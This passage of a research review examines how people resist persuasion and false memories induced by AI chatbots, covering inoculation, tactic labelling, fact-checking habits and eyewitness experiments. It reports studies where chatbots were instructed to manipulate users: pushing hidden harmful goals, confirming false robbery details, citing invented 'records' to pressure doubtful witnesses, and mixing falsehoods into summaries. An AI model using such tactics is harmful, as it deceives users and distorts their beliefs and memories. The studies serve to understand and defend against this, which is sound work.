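An AI persuader may also use none of the techniques that people have learned to spot. Lessons such as *Bad News* concentrate on fear, scapegoating and conspiracy, but in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Someone who has learned to look for emotional manipulation and finds only statistics might even trust the AI more. A lesson on selective evidence would prepare people better. The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested mentioned one-sided selection but gave people no practice at noticing it.

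### Arguing less with a machine

A good rebuttal doesn't help people who don't bother to make it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue against each participant's initial position. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about their partner.

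People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer negations and words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view.

Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about whether an AI can change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans. Many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in its code. Changing another person's mind is satisfying, so people argue when they think it might work, and they see little point in arguing with a machine. But someone who defends evening exercise has to think of reasons for it, such as relieving stress after work, and those reasons strengthen their original opinion in a way that keeping quiet does not.

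Three further results support the explanation. When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when participants were asked to try to persuade their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a message that people could not answer. If people simply trusted AI more than humans, the AI should have kept its advantage there. This last result also fits the finding by Gallegos and colleagues that labelling a fixed message as AI-written made no difference to its persuasiveness.

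This is strong evidence about the effect of believing that one's partner is an AI, because the researchers assigned that belief at random. The evidence for a link between arguing and resistance is weaker, because telling people that an AI is open to persuasion may also make it seem less authoritative, which could reduce its influence even if they argued no more.

An AI label doesn't matter in every conversation. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study by Esther Boissin of Cornell University and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. People may defend a conspiracy theory they care about against anyone, whereas few have strong feelings about when to exercise. Good evidence against a false theory may also matter so much that a little more or less arguing makes no difference.

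Reluctance to argue could explain part of the AI's lead over humans in other experiments. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, and they may have argued less for that reason. The same explanation could also apply to the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI's long, almost instant replies must have strongly suggested to many people that they were talking to an AI. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages reduced the amount of information it gave, and may also have made it seem more like someone worth arguing with.

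Unlike a personality trait, arguing back is a choice. Trying to persuade the chatbot, or at least writing down one's own reasons before reading its reply, might provide some protection. But people will think of reasons that support whatever they already believe. Someone who is wrong about a medicine and argues skilfully with an accurate chatbot may end up more wrong, so the habit builds resistance without necessarily improving discernment.

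### Inoculation before an AI conversation

No experiment seems to have fully inoculated people, using weakened arguments and rebuttals, and then had an AI argue with them. Komissarov writes that using inoculation against distortion by AI systems has a basis in theory but hasn't been tested empirically. Two studies from 2026 come close to such an experiment.

In the study of the barking cartoon dog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed two of the groups on manipulative tactics beforehand. Both groups followed the chatbot about 12 percentage points less often than people without protection, but neither difference was quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .073 for both). One of the two groups also wrote an example of a manipulative message, much as players of *Bad News* do, but did no better than the other. Briefed people marked about 10% of the manipulative messages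 and unprotected people marked 4%, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM* also resembles inoculation, because people saw manipulative text and put together a persuasive message themselves. Its benefit was similar in size, though some of it may have come from the material on how AI models learn.

Neither lesson prepared people to rebut an argument. In both studies, the AI mostly tried to influence a choice or get money, so the results provide little evidence about long factual debates. Inoculation theory predicts, though this remains unconfirmed, that a lesson will help when the AI uses an argument or technique people have practised against and, to some extent, when it uses new arguments against the same belief. The theory gives less reason to expect protection when the AI relies on accurate but selective facts about a subject the lesson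 didn't cover.

### Naming tactics as they appear

People may resist more easily if something points out persuasion tactics during the conversation. Smith and colleagues describe their system, DISARM, as a way to inoculate people as they talk. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful goal. For example, it might push risky decisions on someone who asked about managing money.

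The 250 people in the control group simply had the conversation. The other 238 saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it contained emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and the hidden goal it might serve.

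People shown these labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the control group. They also considered its advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned. The benefit was much larger than the barking dog's, whose best kind of alert reduced compliance by about a quarter. The dog's alerts named a suspected tactic and asked people to reflect, while DISARM also explained the tactic and revealed a motive. However, one study counted decisions and the other tracked beliefs.

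The 78% figure probably overstates what such labels would achieve in ordinary use. The notice alone may have caused much of the reduction, because the control group received no warning. Some people may also have underreported how much they changed their minds because they didn't want to admit that an obviously manipulative chatbot had influenced them. And Smith and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to back off when someone resisted, which a determined persuader wouldn't do.

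DISARM also had an unrealistic advantage in labeling tactics. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM read that plan, but software monitoring a real persuader would have only the text. An AI model asked to identify the tactics from 100 replies agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The two judges, both members of the research team, agreed only moderately with each other.

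## Checking claims outside the conversation

People without a system like DISARM can still look up a claim in a source the chatbot's operator doesn't control. Short courses have taught many students to check websites this way, but checking a chatbot's answers is harder. Most people say they check them at least sometimes, yet in an experiment that tracked browsing, participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones.

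### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers soon leave an unfamiliar website and open new tabs to find out what others say about the organisation behind it. Researchers call this lateral reading. Many people instead read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its design, its web address or how convincing it sounds. Andrews (2022) reports in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that suspect websites fooled historians and undergraduates far more easily than they fooled fact-checkers.

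Schools can teach lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues compared 271 high school students who took six lessons of about an hour each with 228 students in matched classes that followed the usual curriculum. Lateral reading can raise trust in a source as well as lower it. In one lesson, students looked up a malaria charity whose plain .com website asks for money, and found that a respected charity evaluator rates it highly. They also looked up a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and found that he sells supplements and that US regulators have warned him three times about illegal health claims.

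The students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Andrews reports that their scores doubled, but only to half the possible points. Students could not have earned full marks by distrusting every source, because some of Wineburg and colleagues' test items asked which of two sources was more trustworthy. One item paired a well-sourced Wikipedia article with a student's essay on a college website.

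Later trials were larger or easier to run but had weaker designs. At Georgia State University, 3,488 students took a test before and after a politics course that included 150 minutes of online lessons, and their scores rose 18%, according to the Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking*. *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (McGrew and Breakstone, 2022) also found a significant rise among 574 students whose biology and geography teachers had built the lessons into their courses. Both results come from before-and-after comparisons, so practice with the test may explain some of the gain.

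Lessons can greatly change what students do. In an online college nutrition course, only 3 of 87 students left the original site to consult another source before the lessons, and 67 did so afterwards. But these students knew they were taking a test about online sources, and may be less careful when nobody is grading them. In a Canadian programme, many students said before the lessons that they favoured some of these strategies, but they rarely used them. The benefits may also fade. Van der Linden and colleagues describe two digital literacy programmes whose effects were still present after three weeks but weakened over time.

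### Accuracy prompts

Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether something is true. In a typical experiment, people judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline and then say how willing they would be to share a series of true and false ones. The theory is that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, not because they believe it. A prompt adds no evidence, so it can help only by getting people to use what they already know or look something up.

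The team that developed these prompts combined the results of 20 of its own experiments, with 26,863 people in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's average willingness to share false headlines was 0.31 with a prompt and 0.34 without one, while the average for true headlines hardly differed. The gap between true and false headlines grew by about 72%, but that percentage is large mainly because the gap without a prompt was only about 0.05.

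Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated a well-known experiment on COVID-19 headlines and found no significant effect with 701 people (p = .67). After they recruited another 882, the effect was significant (p = .017) but about half as large as in the original. That p-value is somewhat too low because it isn't adjusted for testing the data twice.

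The two sides also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on American conservatives, and eventually jointly analyzed 21 datasets with 27,828 people. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, they report that in all 70 versions of the analysis, prompts improved what Republicans or conservatives were willing to share. The effect differed significantly between the political camps in half of the versions, and single-headline prompts worked better on Democrats.

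The evidence on other traits is less clear. In the original team's 20 experiments, prompts helped older, more reflective and more attentive people most. Roozenbeek and colleagues found no link between reflection and how much the prompts helped, and no significant effect among people who passed every attention check.

They also saw hints that the effect wears off after the first few headlines. But van der Linden and colleagues cite a field experiment on Twitter in which a single prompt improved what people shared over 24 hours. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues later showed prompts as adverts to people who had recently shared misinformation. In a trial with 33 million Facebook users, an advert reduced the chance of sharing more of it by 2.6% in the following hour. On Twitter, three adverts a day for more than a week reduced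 the chance of sharing low-quality content by 3.7% to 6.3%. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports a similar reduction of 4.9% in a separate experiment on Facebook Messenger. Even a small effect may be worthwhile for a company that can show such adverts to millions of people cheaply, but a reminder to think about accuracy would do little for any one person.

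### What changes with a chatbot

Lateral reading means checking a claim by investigating who is behind it. This helps less with a chatbot, because the same model can be right about one thing and wrong about the next, and someone may have given it hidden instructions. Knowing which company made the chatbot doesn't show whether a particular answer is true, so people have to check the claims directly.

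Many chatbots list sources, but some of those sources don't support the answer or don't exist. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight regular AI users. One had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist. Another said that if a chatbot sounded very confident, she would assume it had already verified the answer and wouldn't check it herself. Confident wording or a list of links can therefore lead people to skip checking.

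Chatbots also make claims faster than anyone can check them. Suppose a chatbot makes 30 factual claims in a ten-minute conversation, six of them are false, and each takes two minutes to look up. Checking them all would take an hour. Someone who spent another ten minutes checking five at random would find one false claim on average. There is about a 30% chance that all five would be true, which would probably leave the person trusting the chatbot more than before.

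Accurate facts can still mislead if they are one-sided, so it may be better to spend the ten minutes checking the conclusion instead of each fact. For example, if a chatbot recommends a supplement, a person could read what an independent health agency says about it instead of looking up each study the chatbot mentioned. Fact-checkers do something similar with websites, but this approach hasn't been tested against AI persuaders.

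### How often people check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they sometimes checked its answers, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They mostly looked for more information online, read the sources the AI gave, or looked at what other people had said about the subject. Comparing several chatbots was one of the least common methods.

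How often people say they check a chatbot's claims depends a lot on what they are asked. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verified factual content from a chatbot, and 52% said they always verified numbers. The samples differed, and someone might always check facts but never recipe ideas. Still, it is hard to believe that two thirds of people look up every fact a chatbot gives them.

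In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never visited one.

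Checking was therefore mostly a habit that people either had or lacked. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is an unreliable way to find its errors. Many participants said they checked answers that sounded wrong, but an answer's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links.

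The experiment probably overstates how much people check in daily life. Participants knew the researchers were recording their browsing, the search button was in front of them, and most people invited had dropped out when asked to install the extension.

### Buttons and warning icons

If people seldom check claims unprompted, chatbot designers could make checking easier. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got a false answer, sometimes an absurd one, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Half of the assistant's versions were highly conversational. The researchers also varied the verification tool, showing people either none, a small icon warning of possible errors, a button they could click to check the answer, or a button they had to click.

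Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a more conversational assistant more, even when its answer was badly wrong. They found that its manner made people less likely to think of it as a machine that lacks human judgement, a belief that would otherwise have made them wary. Similarly, in a question-answering experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis.

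McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who clicked a button and checked; the warning icon alone did not reduce it. Nearly half of people clicked when it was optional. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, but the version that required clicking avoids that problem.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results show that the tool made people more resistant, but not that it made them better at telling true answers from false ones. A dishonest operator could also leave the button out, or add one that always confirms the chatbot's answer.

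In another experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included labels showing how confident the chatbot was or which sources it had used. These labels slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Similarly, students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues discounted a bad adviser only after seeing the correct answers. In both cases, learning whether the answers were right mattered more than signals about their reliability.

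### When checking fails

People who checked more websites in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues were no more accurate, partly because the researchers had given the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results for each question. A hurried search could easily seem to confirm that answer. For example, one question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many websites name Asian elephants, which a better-known study tested in 2006. Searching should help more on questions where most websites are right.

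Searching can strengthen a false belief. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which people who searched online to evaluate a false or misleading news article became 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable results. Searching for a claim in the persuader's own words may make this worse, because pages that use those words often spread the claim.

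The researchers suggest consulting a second AI to check a chatbot's claims, but their data support this advice only weakly. Participants who used other AI tools more, including the summaries above search results, were more accurate overall. However, the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more, so the link may reflect what kind of person asks a second AI. Using other AI tools was also associated with accuracy only when the first chatbot was right (p = .019). When it was wrong, which is when people need protection, there was no clear benefit (p = .329), though a modest one remains possible.

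Two AI systems may make the same mistake if they learned from the same websites. For ordinary political questions, though, an AI that nobody has told to persuade may be as good a source as an internet search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that the two raised people's knowledge about equally. Breaking news is riskier because reliable reports may not exist yet. The Sun Malaysia's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* reported that people who asked chatbots such as Grok to check rumours during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025 received more falsehoods.

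Knowledge of chatbots seems to affect how well people check claims more than how often. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI terms and tools didn't check more, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (p = .012). People who felt familiar with a question's subject were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because a wrong answer that sounded right gave them no reason to look further. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

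The hardest problem to solve may be that people convinced by a chatbot see little reason to check its claims elsewhere unless someone warns them. Costello and colleagues gave such a warning before their AI corrected the conspiracy beliefs it had promoted.

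## False memories and remembering where information came from

People rarely look up something they think they saw for themselves, so a false claim is especially hard to correct once it has become a memory. In the first experiment to test this danger with an AI chatbot, people watched a video of a robbery. Those the chatbot then asked misleading questions accepted false details more than three times as often as those who were asked no misleading questions. Warnings and good general cognitive ability give some protection against misleading suggestions from other sources, but researchers have hardly begun to test whether they also protect against chatbots.

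### How a suggestion becomes a memory

Most research on suggested memories follows a design that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus developed in the 1970s. Participants watch an event, such as a filmed car crash, then receive misleading information about it, often within a question, and take a test on what they saw. The misinformation effect is how many more errors misled participants make than people who saw the same event but received no false information.

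Changing one word in a question can change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, Loftus and John Palmer asked people how fast two cars had been going when they "contacted" or "smashed" each other. The average estimate was 32 miles per hour for "contacted" and 41 for "smashed", according to *Visual memory*. In a second experiment, which Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea*, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely than people who had heard "hit" to say a week later that they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

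In another well-known experiment, people saw a car at a stop sign, and some later read a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many of those who read the question then remembered a yield sign. *Time in mind* describes three explanations. The false detail may overwrite the original memory. Both may survive, with the false one easier to retrieve. Or people may remember both but wrongly think that the false detail came from the event.

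That last mistake is a failure of source monitoring, which means judging where a remembered detail came from. Memories don't reliably record their source, so people have to infer it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) explain that people use clues such as how much they can see or hear in the memory, where and when it seems to have happened, and whether they recall working something out. If the clues are poor, people rely on how familiar the detail feels or how easily it comes to mind. A witness who reads that a thief wore a green jacket may picture the jacket and, weeks later, mistake that picture for something they saw.

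People are more likely to accept misleading details long after an event, when their original memory has faded and they are less likely to notice a conflict. Repetition also makes acceptance more likely. In a 1996 experiment, people who watched a film of a burglary and a police chase accepted false details more often if questions about the film had mentioned them three times instead of once. People also tend to absorb false details from others only if they consider those people trustworthy enough, according to *Socially induced false memories in the absence of misinformation*.

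Suggestion can even produce memories of whole events. In 1995, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell persuaded about a quarter of their participants that they remembered, fully or in part, getting lost in a shopping mall as a child. A later analysis of eight such studies found a success rate of around 30%. Critics argue that some of these reports may contain real memories of similar events. Loftus and colleagues reply that people normally mix real and false details when they reconstruct the past. These experiments usually took several interviews and the help of relatives, whereas in the AI experiments described below, researchers tried only to change details.

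### Remembering a word that was never on the list

People also form false memories that nobody has suggested to them. The standard test is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, named after the three psychologists who developed it. Participants study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", in which every word is related to "sleep", but "sleep" itself doesn't appear. In the first of Roediger and McDermott's 1995 experiments, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time. (Researchers have since used these lists to study mindfulness as well.)

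One explanation is Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store two kinds of memory at once. Verbatim memory records exact details, such as the words on the list, while gist memory records the general meaning, such as "words about sleeping". Verbatim memory usually fades faster, and "sleep" fits the gist that remains. Similarly, a yield sign fits the gist of "a traffic sign at a junction", so a witness would need a verbatim memory of the red octagon to reject it.

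The theory also explains why young children usually make fewer errors than adults on the word lists, even though they are easier to mislead with suggestions. Children are less likely to connect the words by meaning, so they form a weaker gist, which protects them on this task.

Ost and colleagues found that adults' errors on the two tasks are also nearly unrelated. Loftus and colleagues describe a similar result from 2019. People watched a man walk through a house and handle objects such as a can of Coke, and some were later told that the can was Pepsi. Those who accepted the false details were not noticeably more likely to misremember word lists, or to think they had seen something they had only imagined.

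One proposed reason is that people who absorb information well remember both the event and the misinformation, while people who absorb it poorly remember neither well, so neither group has a clear advantage in resisting the misinformation. Whatever the reason, a word-list score is a poor predictor of how someone would respond to a misleading chatbot.

### Who is easier to mislead

Cognitive ability predicts resistance within the misinformation task. In a 2010 study, Zhu and colleagues showed Chinese students slides of crimes such as a wallet theft and then gave them false details. Students with higher intelligence scores accepted fewer of these details, as did students with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Students with poor perceptual ability accepted more.

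Working memory may help mainly by letting people act on a warning. In 2005, Watson and colleagues told some people in advance how the word lists create false memories. Among the people who were warned, those with greater working memory falsely recalled fewer of the missing words. This suggests that people have to keep the warning in mind while they search their memory, which is harder with less working memory.

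An exceptional memory for one's own life does not guarantee resistance to misinformation. A few people have highly superior autobiographical memory and can recall past events in unusual detail and with great accuracy. In a 2013 study, people with this ability accepted misinformation as often as other people did.

Young children and older adults are generally more susceptible to false memories than young adults, probably because they have fewer cognitive resources for comparing a suggestion with the original memory. The difference doesn't appear in every study. In *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect* (Carnero-Sierra and Menor, 2021), 20 older and 20 younger adults looked at household scenes and then read wrong answers, supposedly from another participant. Both groups later recalled some of the wrong items as their own memories, and the older adults did so no more than the younger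 ones. However, groups of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to give in to leading questions and to pressure from an interviewer. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures it by having people read a story and answer misleading questions about it. The tester then tells them they made mistakes and asks again to see whether they change their answers. Expert witnesses have used the scale in court, but Loftus and colleagues doubt that it predicts behaviour in a real interrogation, because performance on one memory task is a poor predictor of performance on another. The scale would still be interesting to test with chatbots, which can easily ask leading questions and tell people their answers are wrong.

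Findings on personality are less consistent. People who become deeply absorbed in their thoughts and experiences accept more false details, and so do people prone to dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. One study also linked empathy to repeated errors, but another found no strong links with traits other than dissociation.

People who go without sleep before witnessing an event are easier to mislead about it later, and most studies find the same for people who are drunk at the time. People who are drunk only when they hear the misinformation can be more resistant, presumably because they take less of it in (lower "reception", in McGuire's terms). This would also stop them from learning from a true message.

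### Warnings about misinformation

Early studies found that warning people before they encountered misinformation worked well, but warning them afterwards worked much less well. People warned in advance can compare each new detail with their own memory as it arrives, while those warned later have to work out where each remembered detail came from.

Later research found late warnings more effective. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Blank and Launay found that warning people after they had encountered misinformation reduced the misinformation effect by nearly half on average. Results ranged from no benefit in some studies to complete protection in others. Full recovery in some studies suggests that the original memory often survives, because if misinformation always overwrote it, a late warning could at most make people doubt the false detail.

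A warning that identifies the false detail works much better than a general one. In a 2003 study, a warning straight after the misinformation helped when people had met the false detail once, but not when they had met it more often. But a 2022 study found that warnings could help in both cases. The benefit of early warnings can fade after a long delay.

*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (2023) is the closest test of whether warnings protect people from false memories suggested by a talking machine. In two experiments with 120 people in total, a social robot occasionally gave people wrong words before a memory test. The robot influenced people as much as a human did, and 77% of the wrong words became false memories. The researchers then had the robot express doubts about its own information. A single warning made no difference. Warnings about specific words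 did not keep those words out of people's memories either. They did make people more cautious overall, but this looks more like a change in response bias than an improvement in discernment.

These warnings came from the same robot that supplied the errors, much as a chatbot's website may say that the chatbot can make mistakes. The result casts doubt on whether such notices work. An independent warning that named the false details might be more effective, but the robot experiments didn't test one.

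### A chatbot questions witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiment on whether talking to an AI chatbot can create false memories. The 200 participants watched a two-and-a-half-minute silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop, then played Pac-Man for about as long.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 50. One group got no questions at this stage. The other three answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these five asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The first of the three groups answered in an online survey, the second answered a scripted chatbot that moved on to the next question after each answer, and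 the third talked to a generative chatbot, based on GPT-4, that commented on every answer.

The researchers had told this chatbot to confirm answers that accepted a false detail. When someone said yes to the question about the car, it told them they were correct, described what the camera had probably recorded and praised their attention to detail. It also pressured people who had doubts. One participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, and none did. The chatbot replied that the answer didn't match its records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one.

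Everyone answered questions about the video after another short break and again a week later. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

| Questioning after the video | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
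| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are percentages of answers, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of users. People who talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details, or 36.4%, so the result doesn't mean that 36.4% of people were misled and the rest weren't.

The generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the survey (p = .012) or the scripted chatbot (p = .040). The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so a chat window alone seems to add little. The more likely cause is that the generative chatbot confirmed and repeated false details. A scripted program could also say "correct" and repeat a detail, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect required an AI that adapts its replies.

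A week later, errors in the generative chatbot group had held steady, but errors in the control group had nearly doubled, shrinking the gap from about 26 percentage points to about 16. The most likely reason for the increase is that everyone had answered questions about the false details in the first test, and some people later confused those questions with the video.

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 versus 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3). That comparison is misleading because the higher figure may largely reflect the greater number of false memories. A false memory scored at least 1 on this scale, so the control group's average could be below 1 only if people without false memories were counted as zeros.

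Some participants may also have believed the details without remembering them. A chatbot that introduces itself as a police AI and cites "records" gives people a reason to answer yes even if they can't picture a tattoo. Loftus and colleagues describe a recent repeat of the stop-sign experiment, in which researchers concluded that the wish to give the expected answer may explain part of the misinformation effect, but that real changes in memory also play a substantial part. Either kind of error would harm a police investigation.

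The researchers tested 17 possible predictors of false memory. People formed more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime. The first two results would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the result for interest in crime (p = .012) would not. The two kinds of experience probably overlap heavily, which makes their opposite effects hard to interpret. Perhaps people who use chatbots have seen them make mistakes, while people who only know about AI expect it to be accurate.

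Age, education, need for cognition and trust in the AI did not significantly predict false memories. People higher in need for cognition formed slightly fewer, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 people in four groups, the study could have missed modest effects. It also does not report testing whether any trait mattered more with the generative chatbot than with the survey, so these results don't show who is especially vulnerable to AI.

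### Misleading discussions and summaries

Asking a chatbot about something you have read is more common than being interviewed by one for the police. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Two groups then read an AI-written summary of the article, and two discussed it with GPT-4o. In each pair, one group's summary or chatbot was honest, and the other's mixed false points with true ones. A fifth group neither read a summary nor used the chatbot.

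Everyone then said whether each of 15 points, ten true and five false, had appeared in the original article. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and recognised the fewest true points. The study's abstract says that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance.

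The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their correct memories than the honest versions did. People who feel unsure of what they read may accept the next false detail more easily, though the experiment didn't test this. It had only 36 people per group and tested their memories straight away. In ordinary life, people could also reopen the article to check what it said.

### Edited pictures

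AI can distort memories without a conversation, for example when a phone automatically changes a photograph. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 pictures, including holiday views, news photographs and a wedding. After a short game, people saw a second set. For some, AI had changed 12 of the pictures, for instance by making an unsmiling woman smile or adding a military vehicle to a street. Others saw five-second AI-generated videos based on the original or edited pictures. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

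| Second set of pictures | False memories, as a share of the 12 key questions |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 18.9% |
| Videos made from the originals | 23.7% |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% |
| Videos made from the edited pictures | 38.7% |

People knew they were seeing altered versions, because the introduction said the second set would be "filtered" and each picture was labelled as AI-enhanced. They still formed false memories. Every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced false memories, but a label that doesn't say what has changed does little to help people work out which details to distrust.

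People who distrusted official information formed about as many false memories as others. Distrust of the news media may protect someone from believing a false report, but it doesn't help them remember details such as whether a bride was smiling. People's opinions of their own memory and their familiarity with AI filters also made no clear difference, while age had a small but significant effect.

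### Mistaking an AI's idea for one's own

People can also forget that a chatbot gave them an idea. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then write a sentence about each one. Participants got half their ideas from a chatbot and thought of the other half themselves. They also wrote half the sentences with the chatbot and half alone, which gave four combinations. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

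| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% |

The last figure is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When people put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. They seem to have judged the idea's source partly by who wrote the sentence. Source monitoring theory would predict this, because the effort of writing is one of the clues people use. Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by about 12 percentage points for ideas.

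This matters for persuasion because people can't discount an argument for coming from an unreliable chatbot if they think the argument was their own. Someone who takes a point from a chatbot, puts it into an email and later learns that the chatbot was biased may never connect the point to the chatbot. Writing assistants could create the same problem, since their suggestions become part of a person's own text. But Zindulka and colleagues studied neutral problems with a helpful chatbot, and they didn't measure whether people believed an idea more strongly after forgetting its source.

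The effect may also differ outside the experiment. When using the chatbot, participants had to copy its text and could only delete parts of it, whereas people normally edit a chatbot's suggestions. Heavier editing would probably make the source even harder to remember.

### Protections in AI experiments

The most encouraging results come from studies of static AI-written text. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memories and changed how they saw the incident, especially among those who identified strongly with the police.

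Looking for errors in the report largely prevented this, and so did watching footage from a police officer's body camera, though the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as partial. Looking for errors may be harder in a conversation with a chatbot than in a written report, because the chatbot can repeat a false detail or tell a doubtful witness that the records contradict them. The footage should help in either case because it shows what happened.

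Changing the chatbot's instructions might be another safeguard. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second robbery video and write a witness statement with GPT's help. Some used a GPT that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses, and the rest used ordinary GPT. How clearly people felt they remembered the event matched their actual recall better in the protocol group. The sample was very small and nobody wrote a statement without AI, so the study can't show whether either version made memories better or worse.

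A carefully designed chatbot can help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had 90 adults act as witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third answered neutral questions from a chatbot, a third answered a human interviewer, and the rest answered no questions. In a full interview a week later, people who had used the chatbot correctly recalled about 57 of 111 details, compared with 52 for those who had spoken to a person and 38 for those who had not been questioned.

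Dando and Adam gave nobody false information, so their study doesn't show whether recalling an event early protects people against a misleading chatbot. In 2009, Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found that people who took a memory test before hearing misinformation could become more likely to accept it, perhaps because the test drew their attention to the details that the misinformation then changed. A written account may still be useful as a record to consult later, even if writing it doesn't make the memory more resistant.

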